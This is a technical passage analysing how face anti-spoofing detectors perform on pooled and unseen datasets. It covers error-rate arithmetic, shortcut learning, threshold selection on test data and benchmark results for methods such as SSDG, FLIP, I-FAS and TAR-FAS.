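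The pool has ten datasets: the eight in the table of common datasets above other than CelebA-Spoof, plus HKBU and ROSE-YOUTU. HKBU has rigid masks of eight people, and ROSE-YOUTU has photos, replays and paper masks recorded on phones and tablets. All figures below are percentages.

| Detector | HTER | All attacks passed | Worst attack type passed (APCER) | Bona fide rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
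| Colour texture | 6.33 | 6.1 | 13.86 | 6.58 |
| Image quality | 17.03 | 17.7 | 34.09 | 16.41 |

The study does not list the share of all attacks that a detector accepts as genuine, but it equals twice the HTER minus the BPCER. For the colour detector, it is 2 × 6.33 − 6.58 = 6.1%. This is close to the BPCER, as it should be if the EER threshold from the development set also suits the evaluation set.

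The worst attack type got past the colour detector 13.86% of the time, compared with 6.1% for attacks overall. Costa-Pazo and colleagues do not name that type, but it made up at most 44% of attacks, because a larger share would alone have pushed the overall rate above 6.1%. A rarer type could get through much more often with little effect on the overall rate. Masks, for example, make up 2.5% of the attacks in the eight video datasets. A detector that passed every mask, instead of none, would raise the share of attacks passed by 2.5 percentage points and HTER by only 1.25 points.

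The researchers filtered the pool to one attack type at a time to find the source of the errors. The colour detector's HTER was 2.90% for masks, 3.92% for replays and 4.41% for printed photos, all below the pooled 6.33%. If one detector with one threshold had produced all these figures, the pooled rate would lie between them. The filtered tests must therefore have used different training data or thresholds, so they measure how well a specialised detector handles each type, not which attacks the general detector missed.

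### The same detectors with one dataset left out

The next table gives the colour detector's results when Costa-Pazo and colleagues trained it on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth. It also includes the image-quality detector's HTER for comparison. All figures are percentages. As before, the share of all attacks that the colour detector passed follows from its HTER and BPCER.

| Dataset left out | Colour: HTER | Colour: all attacks passed | Colour: worst type passed | Colour: bona fide rejected | Quality: HTER |
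|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DMAD | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.00 |
| HKBU | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.00 |
| SiW | 9.90 | 6.1 | 30.43 | 13.69 | 31.97 |
| CASIA-FASD | 15.45 | 15.2 | 17.78 | 15.73 | 41.57 |
| MSU-MFSD | 17.78 | 22.2 | 56.66 | 13.33 | 31.11 |
| REPLAY-MOBILE | 18.30 | 14.6 | 23.96 | 22.02 | 26.89 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK | 25.11 | 14.8 | 31.25 | 35.44 | 27.61 |
| ROSE-YOUTU | 27.42 | 10.5 | 25.25 | 44.32 | 37.88 |
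| OULU-NPU | 34.27 | 65.2 | 72.22 | 3.33 | 34.68 |
| CSMAD | 40.05 | 55.1 | 55.10 | 25.00 | 40.51 |
| Mean | 18.8 | – | – | – | 34.6 |

The mean HTER is three times the pooled figure for the colour detector and twice the pooled figure for the quality detector. Random guessing gives an HTER of 50%. Differences in dataset size don't explain the gap. The mean gives every dataset equal weight, while large datasets dominate the pooled figure, but weighting the ten results by the number of videos in each dataset still gives about 23.5% for the colour detector and 33.9% for the quality detector.

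The colour detector made no errors on 3DMAD and HKBU, whose attacks all use rigid masks. When either dataset was left out of training, the other stayed in, so the detector had already seen rigid masks. The samples are also small. The quality detector's BPCER of 58.00% on 3DMAD matches 29 errors in 50 videos, which suggests that the evaluation set has five people and therefore 25 attack videos. By the rule of 3, zero errors in 25 independent attacks support only an APCER below 12%.

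Leaving CSMAD out of the training data also removes all silicone masks, so the HTER of 40.05% on CSMAD could be due to the new dataset, the new attack type, or both. The sample is small here too, as the error rates match 27 of 49 attacks accepted and 6 of 24 bona fide videos rejected.

OULU-NPU is a clearer case because it contains only printed photos and screen replays, which most of the other datasets also have. The colour detector passed about two thirds of OULU-NPU's attacks but rejected only 3.33% of its bona fide videos. On ROSE-YOUTU, the detector's error rate was higher on bona fide videos than on attacks. Part of the error on both datasets must therefore come from a threshold that suited the nine training datasets but not the tenth.

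Costa-Pazo and colleagues conclude that neither detector performs well on a new dataset that contains several attack types. They say ACER was above 22% in all such cases, but the colour detector's ACER on CASIA-FASD was 16.75%. This exception hardly weakens their conclusion.

They also used GRAD-GPAD's categories to withhold one kind of recording at a time from training and test on it. The figures are percentages.

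| Withheld from training and used for testing | Colour: HTER | Colour: worst type passed | Quality: HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled test) | 6.33 | 13.86 | 17.03 |
| Digital cameras | 7.42 | 26.76 | 24.85 |
| Phones and tablets | 9.08 | 15.07 | 21.11 |
| Webcams | 12.16 | 48.98 | 28.55 |
| Large faces | 8.33 | 27.50 | 24.48 |
| Small faces | 25.47 | 12.20 | 29.98 |
| Difficult conditions | 41.13 | 86.25 | 36.62 |
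| Favourable conditions | 34.37 | 93.33 | 45.50 |

For the colour detector, a new kind of camera raised HTER by one to six percentage points, far less than a new dataset did on average. This may be because some datasets use two kinds of camera. When the researchers withheld webcam recordings, for example, MSU-MFSD's phone recordings, which show the same kinds of prints and screens, could stay in the training data. In the last two rows, almost everything changes at once between training and testing. For "difficult conditions", the detectors were trained on good cameras and weaker attacks, then tested on poor cameras, sharper prints and screens, rigid and silicone masks, and bad lighting.

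### Detectors that learn only from real faces

The image-quality detector comes from *On Effectiveness of Anomaly Detection Approaches against Unseen Presentation Attacks* (Nikisins, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018), which merged REPLAY-ATTACK, REPLAY-MOBILE and MSU-MFSD, the three datasets used in the 2017 recogniser tests. The paper compared two-class detectors, which learn from both bona fide samples and attacks, with one-class detectors, which learn only from bona fide samples and reject whatever differs too much from them.

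The software documentation for this pool, Idiap's *Executing Other Algorithms*, lists results for four detectors that use image-quality measures.

| Detector | Learns from attacks | HTER, % |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 11.9 |
| Two-class SVM | Yes | 15.3 |
| Gaussian mixture model | No | 20.8 |
| One-class SVM | No | 34.8 |

Both two-class detectors had a lower pooled HTER than both one-class detectors, and logistic regression had the lowest. But Nikisins and colleagues report that the one-class approach generalised better to attack types missing from the training data. Detectors score better on the pooled test by learning particular attacks, which helps less once attackers switch to other methods.

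Rankings may also differ between pools. On the same three datasets, Idiap reported an HTER of 19.7% for an SVM that used texture patterns, worse than the 15.3% for the SVM that used image quality. In GRAD-GPAD, the texture detector was much better than the image-quality detector. The texture features probably differed too, so the choice of datasets may be only part of the reason.

### Adding a dataset's own training images

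Costa-Pazo and colleagues do not break down their pooled result by dataset, so we cannot tell how much the colour detector gained on OULU-NPU, for example, from training on other OULU-NPU recordings. A later study, *Deep Transfer Learning on the Aggregated Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), allows this comparison. Abdullakutty, Elyan and colleagues merged CASIA-FASD, REPLAY-ATTACK and NUAA (an older set of photo attacks on 15 people). They retrained the final layers of four networks, already trained to classify everyday images, to separate real faces from attacks. They then tested the networks on each dataset, on the pool and on SiW, which they had not used for training. The table gives HTER in per cent.

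| Test set | Training set | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY-ATTACK | REPLAY-ATTACK | 20.36 | 8.61 | 29.43 | 6.76 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK | All three | 18.69 | 10.30 | 27.64 | 4.37 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK | The other two | 51.62 | 49.07 | 41.29 | 50.37 |
| CASIA-FASD | CASIA-FASD | 22.14 | 13.61 | 27.16 | 12.85 |
| CASIA-FASD | All three | 20.16 | 11.66 | 28.83 | 12.21 |
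| CASIA-FASD | The other two | 40.64 | 51.57 | 43.82 | 45.23 |
| NUAA | NUAA | 28.41 | 19.08 | 37.00 | 17.40 |
| NUAA | All three | 31.74 | 38.72 | 40.40 | 42.71 |
| NUAA | The other two | 49.30 | 51.07 | 46.37 | 55.76 |
| Pool of three | All three | 25.77 | 26.57 | 34.10 | 25.53 |
| SiW | All three | 46.06 | 48.78 | 46.17 | 38.79 |

DenseNet-121 had an HTER of 4.37% on REPLAY-ATTACK after training on all three datasets. When trained on only the other two, it did no better than chance on the same test images, even though CASIA-FASD also contains photo and replay attacks.

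Compared with training on the tested dataset alone, merged training lowered HTER in six of the twelve cases in the table and raised it in the other six, four of them on NUAA. Apart from NUAA, no change was larger than 2.4 percentage points. These results are more mixed than Abdullakutty and colleagues' conclusion that merged training generally reduced performance on the individual datasets.

The decline on NUAA looks at least partly like a threshold problem. DenseNet-121's accuracy and HTER imply that it rejected about 11% of NUAA's real faces after training on NUAA alone and about 71% after merged training, while the share of attacks it accepted as real fell from about 24% to 15%. Half of NUAA's training images are attacks, compared with 69% in the merged training set, which may have made the network more likely to classify any image as an attack. The researchers suggest other causes, including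 NUAA's lower image quality and its pre-cropped faces.

On SiW, all four networks fell far short of their pooled results. SiW contains only photos and replays, so new attack types can't be the main reason. Some of the errors may come from how the images were prepared. The researchers enlarged SiW's face crops by a random factor of 1.1 to 1.4 to include some background, a step they do not describe for the other datasets.

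### How merged training reached 99.9%

*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict these results. The researchers tested four small networks on REPLAY-ATTACK, 3DMAD, CSMAD, a dataset of their own, and MSSpoof, which contains printed photos of 21 people, recorded in visible and near-infrared light. Networks trained and tested on the same dataset had an average error of 0.6%, which rose to 47.7% when they were tested on a different dataset. (The researchers call this measure ACER, but their formula pools all attack types, so it is the HTER.) When they trained the networks on all five datasets together, the best one, AttackNet V2.2, reached an average accuracy of 99.9% across the five. They concluded that merged training had solved the problem of generalising to new datasets.

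All five datasets were in the merged networks' training data, so none of the tests used a new dataset. The researchers still describe these tests as "zero-shot transfer", a term for tests on data of a kind the network has never seen, and label them "cross" in a comparison with earlier work. The journal version, *Deep learning models for robust facial liveness detection* (2026), keeps the label, but its conclusion accurately calls the same result a "within-dataset scenario".

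The appropriate baseline is therefore 0.6%, not 47.7%. The table compares each network's average HTER (%) over the five datasets after training on one dataset at a time and after training on all five.

| Network | Trained on the tested dataset only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|
| LivenessNet | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| AttackNet V1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| AttackNet V2.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| AttackNet V2.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

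Merged training improved one network and made the other three worse. The researchers also changed the learning rates and other settings for the merged training, so these differences don't come from the data alone. But the table does not show that merging helps in general, even on familiar datasets.

The training and test sets also probably contained some of the same people. Kuznetsov and colleagues state that they separated the data by subject, and they write in the journal version's conclusion that no identities overlapped. But the procedure in their methods section groups frames by video and randomly assigns 80% of the videos to training and 20% to testing. As in the earlier example of SiW, such a split puts nearly everyone in both sets. Each person in 3DMAD has 15 videos, and the chance that all of them land in the training set is only about 3.5%. For datasets of still images, the procedure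 guarantees only that no image appears in both sets. MSSpoof has five bona fide images of each person per setting and type of light, which could easily end up in both sets. The researchers have published their split definitions, so readers can check which description is correct.

The way they prepared the images may have made the test even easier. They removed images with low quality scores and, where one class was larger, kept only enough of its best images to match the smaller class.

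### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A detector can do well in a pooled test without learning anything about attacks. In a hypothetical example, dataset A consists mostly of attacks, dataset B consists mostly of bona fide samples, and each uses its own camera. A detector that recognises only the camera can label everything from A an attack and everything from B bona fide, and it will be right about most samples.

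| Dataset | Bona fide samples | Attacks | Bona fide rejected | Attacks passed | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50% |
| B | 900 | 100 | 0 (0%) | 100 (100%) | 50% |
| Pool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 10% |

The detector is useless within either dataset, and an attacker in front of camera B would always get in, even though the pool is balanced and an HTER of 10% seems respectable. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the available data but has no reliable connection with what the label describes.

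Real datasets have less extreme ratios. In a pool of 3DMAD and REPLAY-ATTACK, a detector that recognised only the dataset would have a BPCER of 54.1% (200 of 370) and an HTER of 30.9%, and would let through 7.8% of attacks (85 of 1,085). Its accuracy would be 80%, which is one reason to distrust accuracy when the classes are unequal.

The same calculation limits how much this shortcut can explain. For the nine of GRAD-GPAD's ten datasets that have separate counts of bona fide and attack videos, the best strategy that uses only the dataset's name would accept everything from the five with relatively few attacks (3DMAD, HKBU, REPLAY-MOBILE, CSMAD and OULU-NPU) and reject everything else. Its HTER would be 44.4%, so differences in class ratio contributed little to the colour detector's 6.33%. In the pool that Abdullakutty and colleagues built, attacks outnumber real faces in the training part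 of every dataset, though only by 1,748 to 1,743 in NUAA. Knowing the dataset would therefore not improve on calling every image an attack. Kuznetsov and colleagues balanced the classes in each dataset, which removes this form of the shortcut.

Balancing doesn't remove cues that separate the two classes within a single dataset. In the dataset that Kuznetsov and colleagues made themselves, the bona fide videos come from smartphones or the internet and the attacks from a laptop webcam, so a network could score perfectly by recognising the webcam. In 3DMAD, the bona fide videos come from the first two recording sessions and all the attacks from a third, in which one operator presented every mask. Anything specific to that session or operator would identify an attack as reliably as the mask itself. A network trained on a merged dataset can learn one such rule for each source, and each rule will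 raise its score on the pooled test.

Abdullakutty and colleagues suspect that their networks relied on features specific to each dataset, which could explain why DenseNet-121 needed REPLAY-ATTACK's own images to do well on that dataset. But HTER could also rise without any such shortcut if the real traces of a print or screen look different through each camera, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

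A network can apply a separate rule to each source only if it can tell the sources apart, at least implicitly. This is probably easy for many of these datasets. REPLAY-ATTACK's frames measure 320 × 240 pixels, CSMAD has a uniform green background, and half of MSSpoof's images are near-infrared. Cropping and resizing remove some of these differences, but sharpness, noise and colour may still reveal the camera. None of the merged-training studies above measured how well a network can identify an image's source.

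### Checks for shortcuts

Researchers can measure this with little effort by training a network to identify the source dataset from bona fide samples alone and testing it on people who were not in the training data. With ten equally large datasets, guessing would be right 10% of the time. A much higher accuracy would show that the cue is available, though not that the liveness detector uses it.

Reporting errors for each dataset at the common threshold is simpler still. In the invented example, it would show an HTER of 50% in both datasets. Researchers can also calculate, as above, the HTER of a classifier that uses only dataset names and report it next to the detector's result. If the two are close, the pooled figure is weak evidence that the detector can recognize attacks.

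These two checks miss rules that work within a dataset. Researchers can look for those rules by covering the face in every image, then retraining and retesting the detector. An HTER well below 50% then means that the surroundings or the camera reveal whether an image shows an attack. This result needs careful interpretation, because the edge of a sheet of paper or a hand holding a phone is a legitimate sign of an attack. Comparing results on the covered images by attack type helps, since a worn mask usually leaves no such edge.

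For the dataset by Kuznetsov and colleagues, new recordings of a few dozen real people in front of the same laptop would be enough for a first test of the webcam's influence. If the network rejects most of them, it has probably learned to recognise the webcam. For older datasets, whose cameras and rooms may no longer be available, the most practical check is to train the detector twice, with and without the dataset, and compare the errors on the same evaluation set.

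## Testing liveness detectors on a dataset they have not seen

Until 2013, researchers usually tested a new liveness detector on the dataset they had trained it on. That year, in *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?*, de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues trained three detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. They used REPLAY-ATTACK and CASIA-FASD, the only two public video datasets of attacks they knew of.

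### Two datasets in 2013

The first detector compares movement in the face with movement in the background, because a photo in front of a camera tends to move as a whole. The second analyses the texture of single frames, and the third also follows how the texture changes over time. For each detector, the researchers set the threshold at the EER on the development set of the training dataset and kept it fixed. The table gives HTER in per cent.

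| Detector | Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on both | Scores of two detectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | REPLAY-ATTACK | 11.79 | 50.25 | 24.14 | 12.39 |
| Motion | CASIA-FASD | 30.33 | 48.28 | 43.30 | 32.08 |
| Texture | REPLAY-ATTACK | 15.45 | 47.05 | 19.07 | 21.66 |
| Texture | CASIA-FASD | 23.19 | 57.90 | 45.92 | 47.16 |
| Texture over time | REPLAY-ATTACK | 8.51 | 50.64 | 10.67 | 26.04 |
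| Texture over time | CASIA-FASD | 23.75 | 61.33 | 42.04 | 38.18 |

All six error rates on the other dataset lie between 47% and 62%, about as bad as guessing or worse. Where the error rate was 61.33%, reversing every decision would have lowered it to 38.67%. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these error rates, because the ROC curves, which cover every threshold, also got worse.

For joint training, the researchers merged the training sets, merged the development sets and used one threshold. HTER on CASIA-FASD stayed at 42–46%. They attribute this to the size of REPLAY-ATTACK, which has twice as many videos. The development data used to set the threshold was even less balanced, with 360 videos of 15 people from REPLAY-ATTACK and 48 videos from CASIA-FASD, a fifth of its 240 training videos, which were held out for this purpose. HTER on the joint development set was only 12–20%,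 so it did not reveal the failure on CASIA-FASD.

Their other approach was to train a separate detector on each dataset and add the normalised scores. This works best if the two detectors make unrelated errors, which the researchers measured with the Q-statistic:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₀₁N₁₀) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₀₁N₁₀)

N₁₁ is the number of samples that both detectors classify correctly, N₀₀ is the number that both get wrong, and N₀₁ and N₁₀ are the numbers that only one gets right. Q is near 0 when the detectors' errors are unrelated. For the motion detectors, Q was 0.11 on REPLAY-ATTACK and −0.14 on CASIA-FASD, and adding their scores gave almost the same HTER as training on the tested dataset alone. For both texture methods, Q was −0.41 on CASIA-FASD, so one detector tended to be right where the other was wrong. Their HTER there was still far above the HTER from training on CASIA-FASD alone.

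Both approaches use training data from the tested dataset, so they don't show how a detector would perform on a third dataset. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues call the benefit of adding scores in that case "only speculative".

### Three datasets for training, one for testing

Two later datasets, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU, made such a test possible. The MICO benchmark combines them with the two older ones and holds out each of the four in turn for testing. For example, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) uses five frames from each video, crops the faces to 224 × 224 pixels, and reports HTER for each test and the average. Each run produces a different detector, so the average describes the training method rather than any single detector.

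Researchers call each dataset a domain and the task domain generalisation. In *Domain Generalization via Ensemble Stacking for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Muhammad, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) contrast it with domain adaptation, in which developers know the target dataset during training. They consider generalisation more important for detecting presentation attacks because whoever runs the system cannot control the attackers.

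### How detectors learn from several datasets

The simplest method is to pool the training images and ignore where they came from, but the detector may then learn a separate shortcut for each source. Adversarial alignment tries to prevent this by hiding the source from the classifier. One network turns each face into a vector of features. From that vector, a liveness classifier predicts whether the face is real, and a second classifier, the discriminator, guesses which dataset the image came from. Developers train the discriminator to guess well and train the feature network to make it fail. The feature network therefore minimises

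L = L_class − λ × L_domain

L_class is the liveness classifier's loss, L_domain is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the balance between them. The discriminator's loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct dataset. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the discriminator assigns equal probability to three datasets, the loss is ln 3, or 1.10. Because λL_domain is subtracted from the total loss, training the feature network to minimize that total pushes the discriminator's predictions towards chance. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) notes that training the two networks against each other is often unstable and slow.

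Alignment can also go too far. Real faces are much the same kind of thing in every dataset, but the attacks differ, since one dataset has warped and cut photos and another has tablet screens. Forcing all of them into one group may destroy features that the detector needs. SSDG, the method from *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020), therefore treats the two classes differently. It applies adversarial alignment only to real faces and uses a triplet loss to arrange the groups:

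L_triplet = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m)

Here a is the vector of one image, p is the vector of another image from the same group, n comes from a different group, and m is a margin. With three training datasets there are four groups: all real faces together, and the attacks from each dataset separately. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 to p and 0.4 to n, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.2, and it falls to zero once the squared distance to n reaches 0.6. The full loss for the feature network adds this term to the adversarial one:

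L = L_class − λ₁ × L_domain (real faces only) + λ₂ × L_triplet

Training draws the real faces into one compact cluster and leaves the attacks scattered around it. The hope is that an unfamiliar attack will also fall outside the cluster.

*Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes SA-FAS, which lets the features of different datasets stay separate but requires the change from real face to attack to point in the same direction in each. In a simplified case with two features, dataset A has its real faces at (0, 0) and its attacks at (1, 0), while dataset B has them at (0, 3) and (1, 3). The second feature reveals the dataset, but a boundary at 0.5 on the first feature separates real faces from attacks in both. If B's attacks were at (−1, 3) instead, that boundary would classify them all as real. Training can enforce a common direction only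 for the datasets it uses, so the direction may still differ in a new dataset.

More recent methods start from networks already trained on huge image collections. One such network, OpenAI's CLIP, was trained to match images with their captions. A detector called FLIP uses CLIP to compare each face with short descriptions of a real face and a spoof face, and chooses the closer one. I-FAS, the method from *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing*, uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to give a verdict and a one-sentence explanation. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAR-FAS, whose language model first gives a quick answer, then can zoom in or call tools that bring out texture, edges or repeating patterns before it decides.

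In *InstructFLIP*, Lin, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to answer questions about the attack type, lighting, surroundings and camera quality. Its average HTER on seven unseen datasets was 21.96% without these parts and 12.68% with the full system. A version with ordinary classifiers in place of the language model reached 14.39%, so less than a fifth of the improvement came from the language model and the rest came from the detailed labels and other parts of the design.

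Other pretrained networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without captions or labels. Feng and colleagues compared 15 pretrained networks and found that a version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network, had the best average AUC, 96.25%. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen real face scores higher than a randomly chosen attack.) Swin Transformer, the best network trained on labelled images, was less than one percentage point behind.

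The researchers then trained DINOv2 with simulated print colours and screen patterns. They also pasted patches of real faces into attack images and trained the network to classify each patch as well as the whole image, so that it would detect local traces of paper or a screen.

### Scores on the four-dataset benchmark

The table lists HTER in per cent for each left-out dataset. The figures come from comparisons by Feng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gallin-Martel and colleagues. GAC-FAS aligns the training gradients of different datasets, and DRDG reweights the training data.

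| Method | Year | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | REPLAY-ATTACK | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG | 2020 | 7.38 | 10.44 | 11.71 | 15.61 | 11.29 |
| DRDG | 2021 | 12.43 | 19.05 | 15.56 | 15.63 | 15.67 |
| SA-FAS | 2023 | 5.95 | 8.78 | 6.58 | 10.00 | 7.83 |
| FLIP | 2023 | 4.95 | 0.54 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 3.01 |
| GAC-FAS | 2024 | 5.00 | 8.20 | 4.29 | 8.60 | 6.52 |
| I-FAS | 2025 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
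| TAR-FAS | 2026 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| DINOv2 detector (Feng and colleagues) | 2026 | 8.86 | 4.49 | 9.81 | 7.35 | 7.63 |
| DINO-VPT | 2026 | 9.14 | 10.62 | 12.53 | 6.56 | 9.71 |

All three methods with averages near or below 3% use text. They can need a lot of compute to run. I-FAS has about 3.1 billion parameters, while the DINOv2 detector has 87 million. Feng and colleagues describe their detector as the state of the art on this benchmark. It has the highest average AUC of the image-only methods they list, but three of the others have a lower average HTER. DINO-VPT is newer and does worse, although its designers also wanted it to detect digital forgeries.

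Small differences in this table, such as TAR-FAS's lead of 0.03 over I-FAS, mean little. MSU-MFSD has only 70 bona fide videos, so if the researchers tested all of them, rejecting one more would raise HTER there by 0.7 percentage points and the four-dataset average by about 0.2.

Removing a training dataset has a much larger effect. When Feng and colleagues trained their detector on only MSU-MFSD and REPLAY-ATTACK, its HTER rose from 4.49% to 8.29% on CASIA-FASD and from 7.35% to 12.11% on OULU-NPU. Both results were the best among the methods they compared. GAC-FAS did worse, at 16.91% and 17.88%, but its errors also roughly doubled, so the new detector's advantage comes mostly from having lower errors before the training dataset was removed.

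### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold at the point where the two error rates on the test set are equal, so the HTER they report is the test set's EER. A bank could not set the threshold on its own terminals this way, because it would first have to know which log-ins were attacks.

In a hypothetical example, high scores from a detector indicate a real face, and its developers choose a threshold of 0.60 on the development set of their training data.

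| Data | Bona fide scores | Attack scores | Errors at 0.60 | HTER at 0.60 | HTER at the test set's own EER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.72, 0.81, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.08, 0.19, 0.33, 0.45 | None | 0% | 0% |
| New dataset A | 0.41, 0.52, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.18, 0.30 | 2 of 4 bona fide samples rejected | 25% | 0% (at 0.35) |
| New dataset B | 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.74, 0.82 | 3 of 4 attacks passed | 37.5% | 0% (at 0.86) |

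In each dataset, every bona fide sample scores higher than every attack, so the AUC is 100%. The new cameras have only shifted the scores, but that is enough to make the detector reject half of A's users and accept most of B's attackers. Merging A and B reveals the problem even when the threshold is chosen on the test data. The pooled AUC is 80%, and the pooled EER is 37.5% at a threshold of 0.65, whereas the average of the separate EERs would still be zero.

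*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), a study of fake speech detectors, states that applying any strictly increasing function to all of a detector's scores, such as halving them, leaves its ROC curve and EER unchanged. These measures therefore cannot show that a threshold is in the wrong place. To measure this failure, the researchers fix the threshold at the EER point on the source data, apply it to the target data, and report HTER together with the two error rates it averages.

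*Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses the EER to measure how well a detector separates real from fake, independently of its calibration, while acknowledging that the EER needs an "oracle" threshold. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, provided that the result is labelled as an EER and nobody reads it as the error rate of a finished system.

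It is hard to tell how common the practice is, because many papers don't give their threshold rule. Zhang and colleagues report HTER for TAR-FAS without stating one, as do Lin and colleagues for InstructFLIP. *A visualization method for data domain changes in CNN networks* (2024) lists the EER threshold as a usual choice in face anti-spoofing, but which data it comes from matters more. The 2013 study took it from the training dataset. *Deep Transfer Across Domains for Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) also used development data, but MSU-MFSD has no development set, so the researchers made one from half of its test set. Testing on the other half is fairer than tuning and testing on the same samples, though the threshold still depends on labelled attacks from the target dataset.

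*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (November 2026) reports an average HTER of 3.74% on the four datasets, with a threshold chosen on a development partition and frozen before testing. This is higher than the published averages for FLIP, I-FAS and TAR-FAS. However, a fixed threshold is a harder test, so the order could change if all four methods followed the same rule. The result would be strong evidence that the method can be used with a new camera if the development partition came only from the training datasets.

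The evidence on how much a fixed threshold increases error in face anti-spoofing is mostly indirect, such as the colour detector's lopsided errors on OULU-NPU in the GRAD-GPAD tests. Researchers could measure the increase on the MICO benchmark without new recordings or training, just by reporting HTER at the training datasets' threshold beside the EER on the test set.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by recording real users with the new camera and choosing the threshold that rejects a set share of them, such as 5%. In dataset A, this would lower the threshold to about 0.40, which would accept every real user and still reject every attack. This method sets BPCER, but APCER remains unknown until someone tests attacks on the same camera.

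Researchers also choose settings besides thresholds by looking at test results. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, limit TAR-FAS to three tool calls because three worked best in their experiments on the test datasets. One such choice probably has little effect, but a method may involve dozens.

### Near-zero error on four old datasets

An average HTER close to 1% is impressive because the benchmark includes the two datasets on which the detectors of 2013 did no better than chance. But the four datasets are small, and none contains masks. TAR-FAS made no errors on CASIA-FASD, which has 50 people. If each person counts as one trial, the rule of 3 gives an upper bound of 6% on the error rate for new people under the same conditions.

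Researchers have also compared methods on these four datasets for years. Even if each team tests its detector only once, methods that happen to suit these datasets are more likely to get published and copied. Some of the progress in the table may therefore be specific to this benchmark.

An "unseen" dataset is one left out of the last stage of training, but parts of it may still have appeared in the pretraining data. CLIP, DINOv2 and multimodal language models are first trained on very large collections of images, many of them from the web. These collections could include frames from the test datasets, since research papers print examples as figures, and a caption such as "replay attack" might give a text-guided model the label. Copies of entire datasets are less likely, because their owners normally require a signed licence. Feng and colleagues did not check for overlap. Researchers could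 search public pretraining collections for near-copies of the test frames. For models pretrained on private collections, they could test on recordings made after training ended.

### One training dataset, many test datasets

Another way to examine the low scores is to train the detectors on CelebA-Spoof alone. The table compares their average HTER (%) on the same four test datasets after two kinds of training. The right-hand column averages the four results that Zhang and colleagues report for each detector.

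| Detector | Trained on the other three datasets | Trained on CelebA-Spoof |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 3.01 | 17.62 |
| I-FAS | 1.33 | 7.69 |
| TAR-FAS | 1.30 | 6.48 |

All three detectors made five to six times as many errors after training on CelebA-Spoof, although it has far more people than the other datasets. This is probably because the four older datasets, all videos from laptops, phones or similar cameras, resemble one another more than they resemble CelebA-Spoof, which contains web photos. A detector trained on three of the older datasets has therefore already seen much of what is in the fourth.

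The comparison also suggests that the low scores are not mainly due to memorised test images. TAR-FAS starts from the same pretrained model in both columns. If that model had memorised OULU-NPU, for example, its HTER on that dataset should be low after either kind of training, but it is 1.91% after one and 14.45% after the other.

The full tests cover more datasets. Zhang and colleagues use eleven, as in the I-FAS tests, and Lin and colleagues use seven. All figures are percentages. Every column but the last gives HTER, and the last gives the share of real faces that InstructFLIP rejects when its threshold lets through 1% of attacks.

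| Test dataset | I-FAS | TAR-FAS | InstructFLIP | InstructFLIP: real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 2.6 |
| MSU-MFSD | 5.63 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 13.4 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK | 9.15 | 5.75 | 9.12 | 13.5 |
| OULU-NPU | 14.86 | 14.45 | 14.33 | 35.2 |
| WMCA | 20.07 | 9.78 | 19.51 | 60.9 |
| SiW | 4.02 | 8.35 | – | – |
| SiW-M, second version | 10.89 | 11.72 | – | – |
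| ROSE-YOUTU | 5.52 | 3.61 | – | – |
| CASIA-SURF 3DMask | 6.18 | 2.09 | – | – |
| HKBU | 18.64 | 3.48 | – | – |
| HiFiMask | 28.23 | 17.97 | – | – |
| CASIA-SURF CeFA | – | – | 8.49 | 29.8 |
| CASIA-SURF | – | – | 30.33 | 87.9 |
| Average | 11.30 | 7.54 | 12.68 | 34.8 |

TAR-FAS has the lowest average HTER, but some averages cover seven datasets and others eleven, so they aren't directly comparable. On the five datasets that all three detectors were tested on, the average is 7.1% for TAR-FAS, 10.0% for InstructFLIP and 10.2% for I-FAS. The tools seem to help TAR-FAS, since its quick answers, which don't use them, have an average HTER of 10.54% over the eleven datasets. The tools don't help on every dataset, and on SiW the error rate of I-FAS is less than half that of TAR-FAS.

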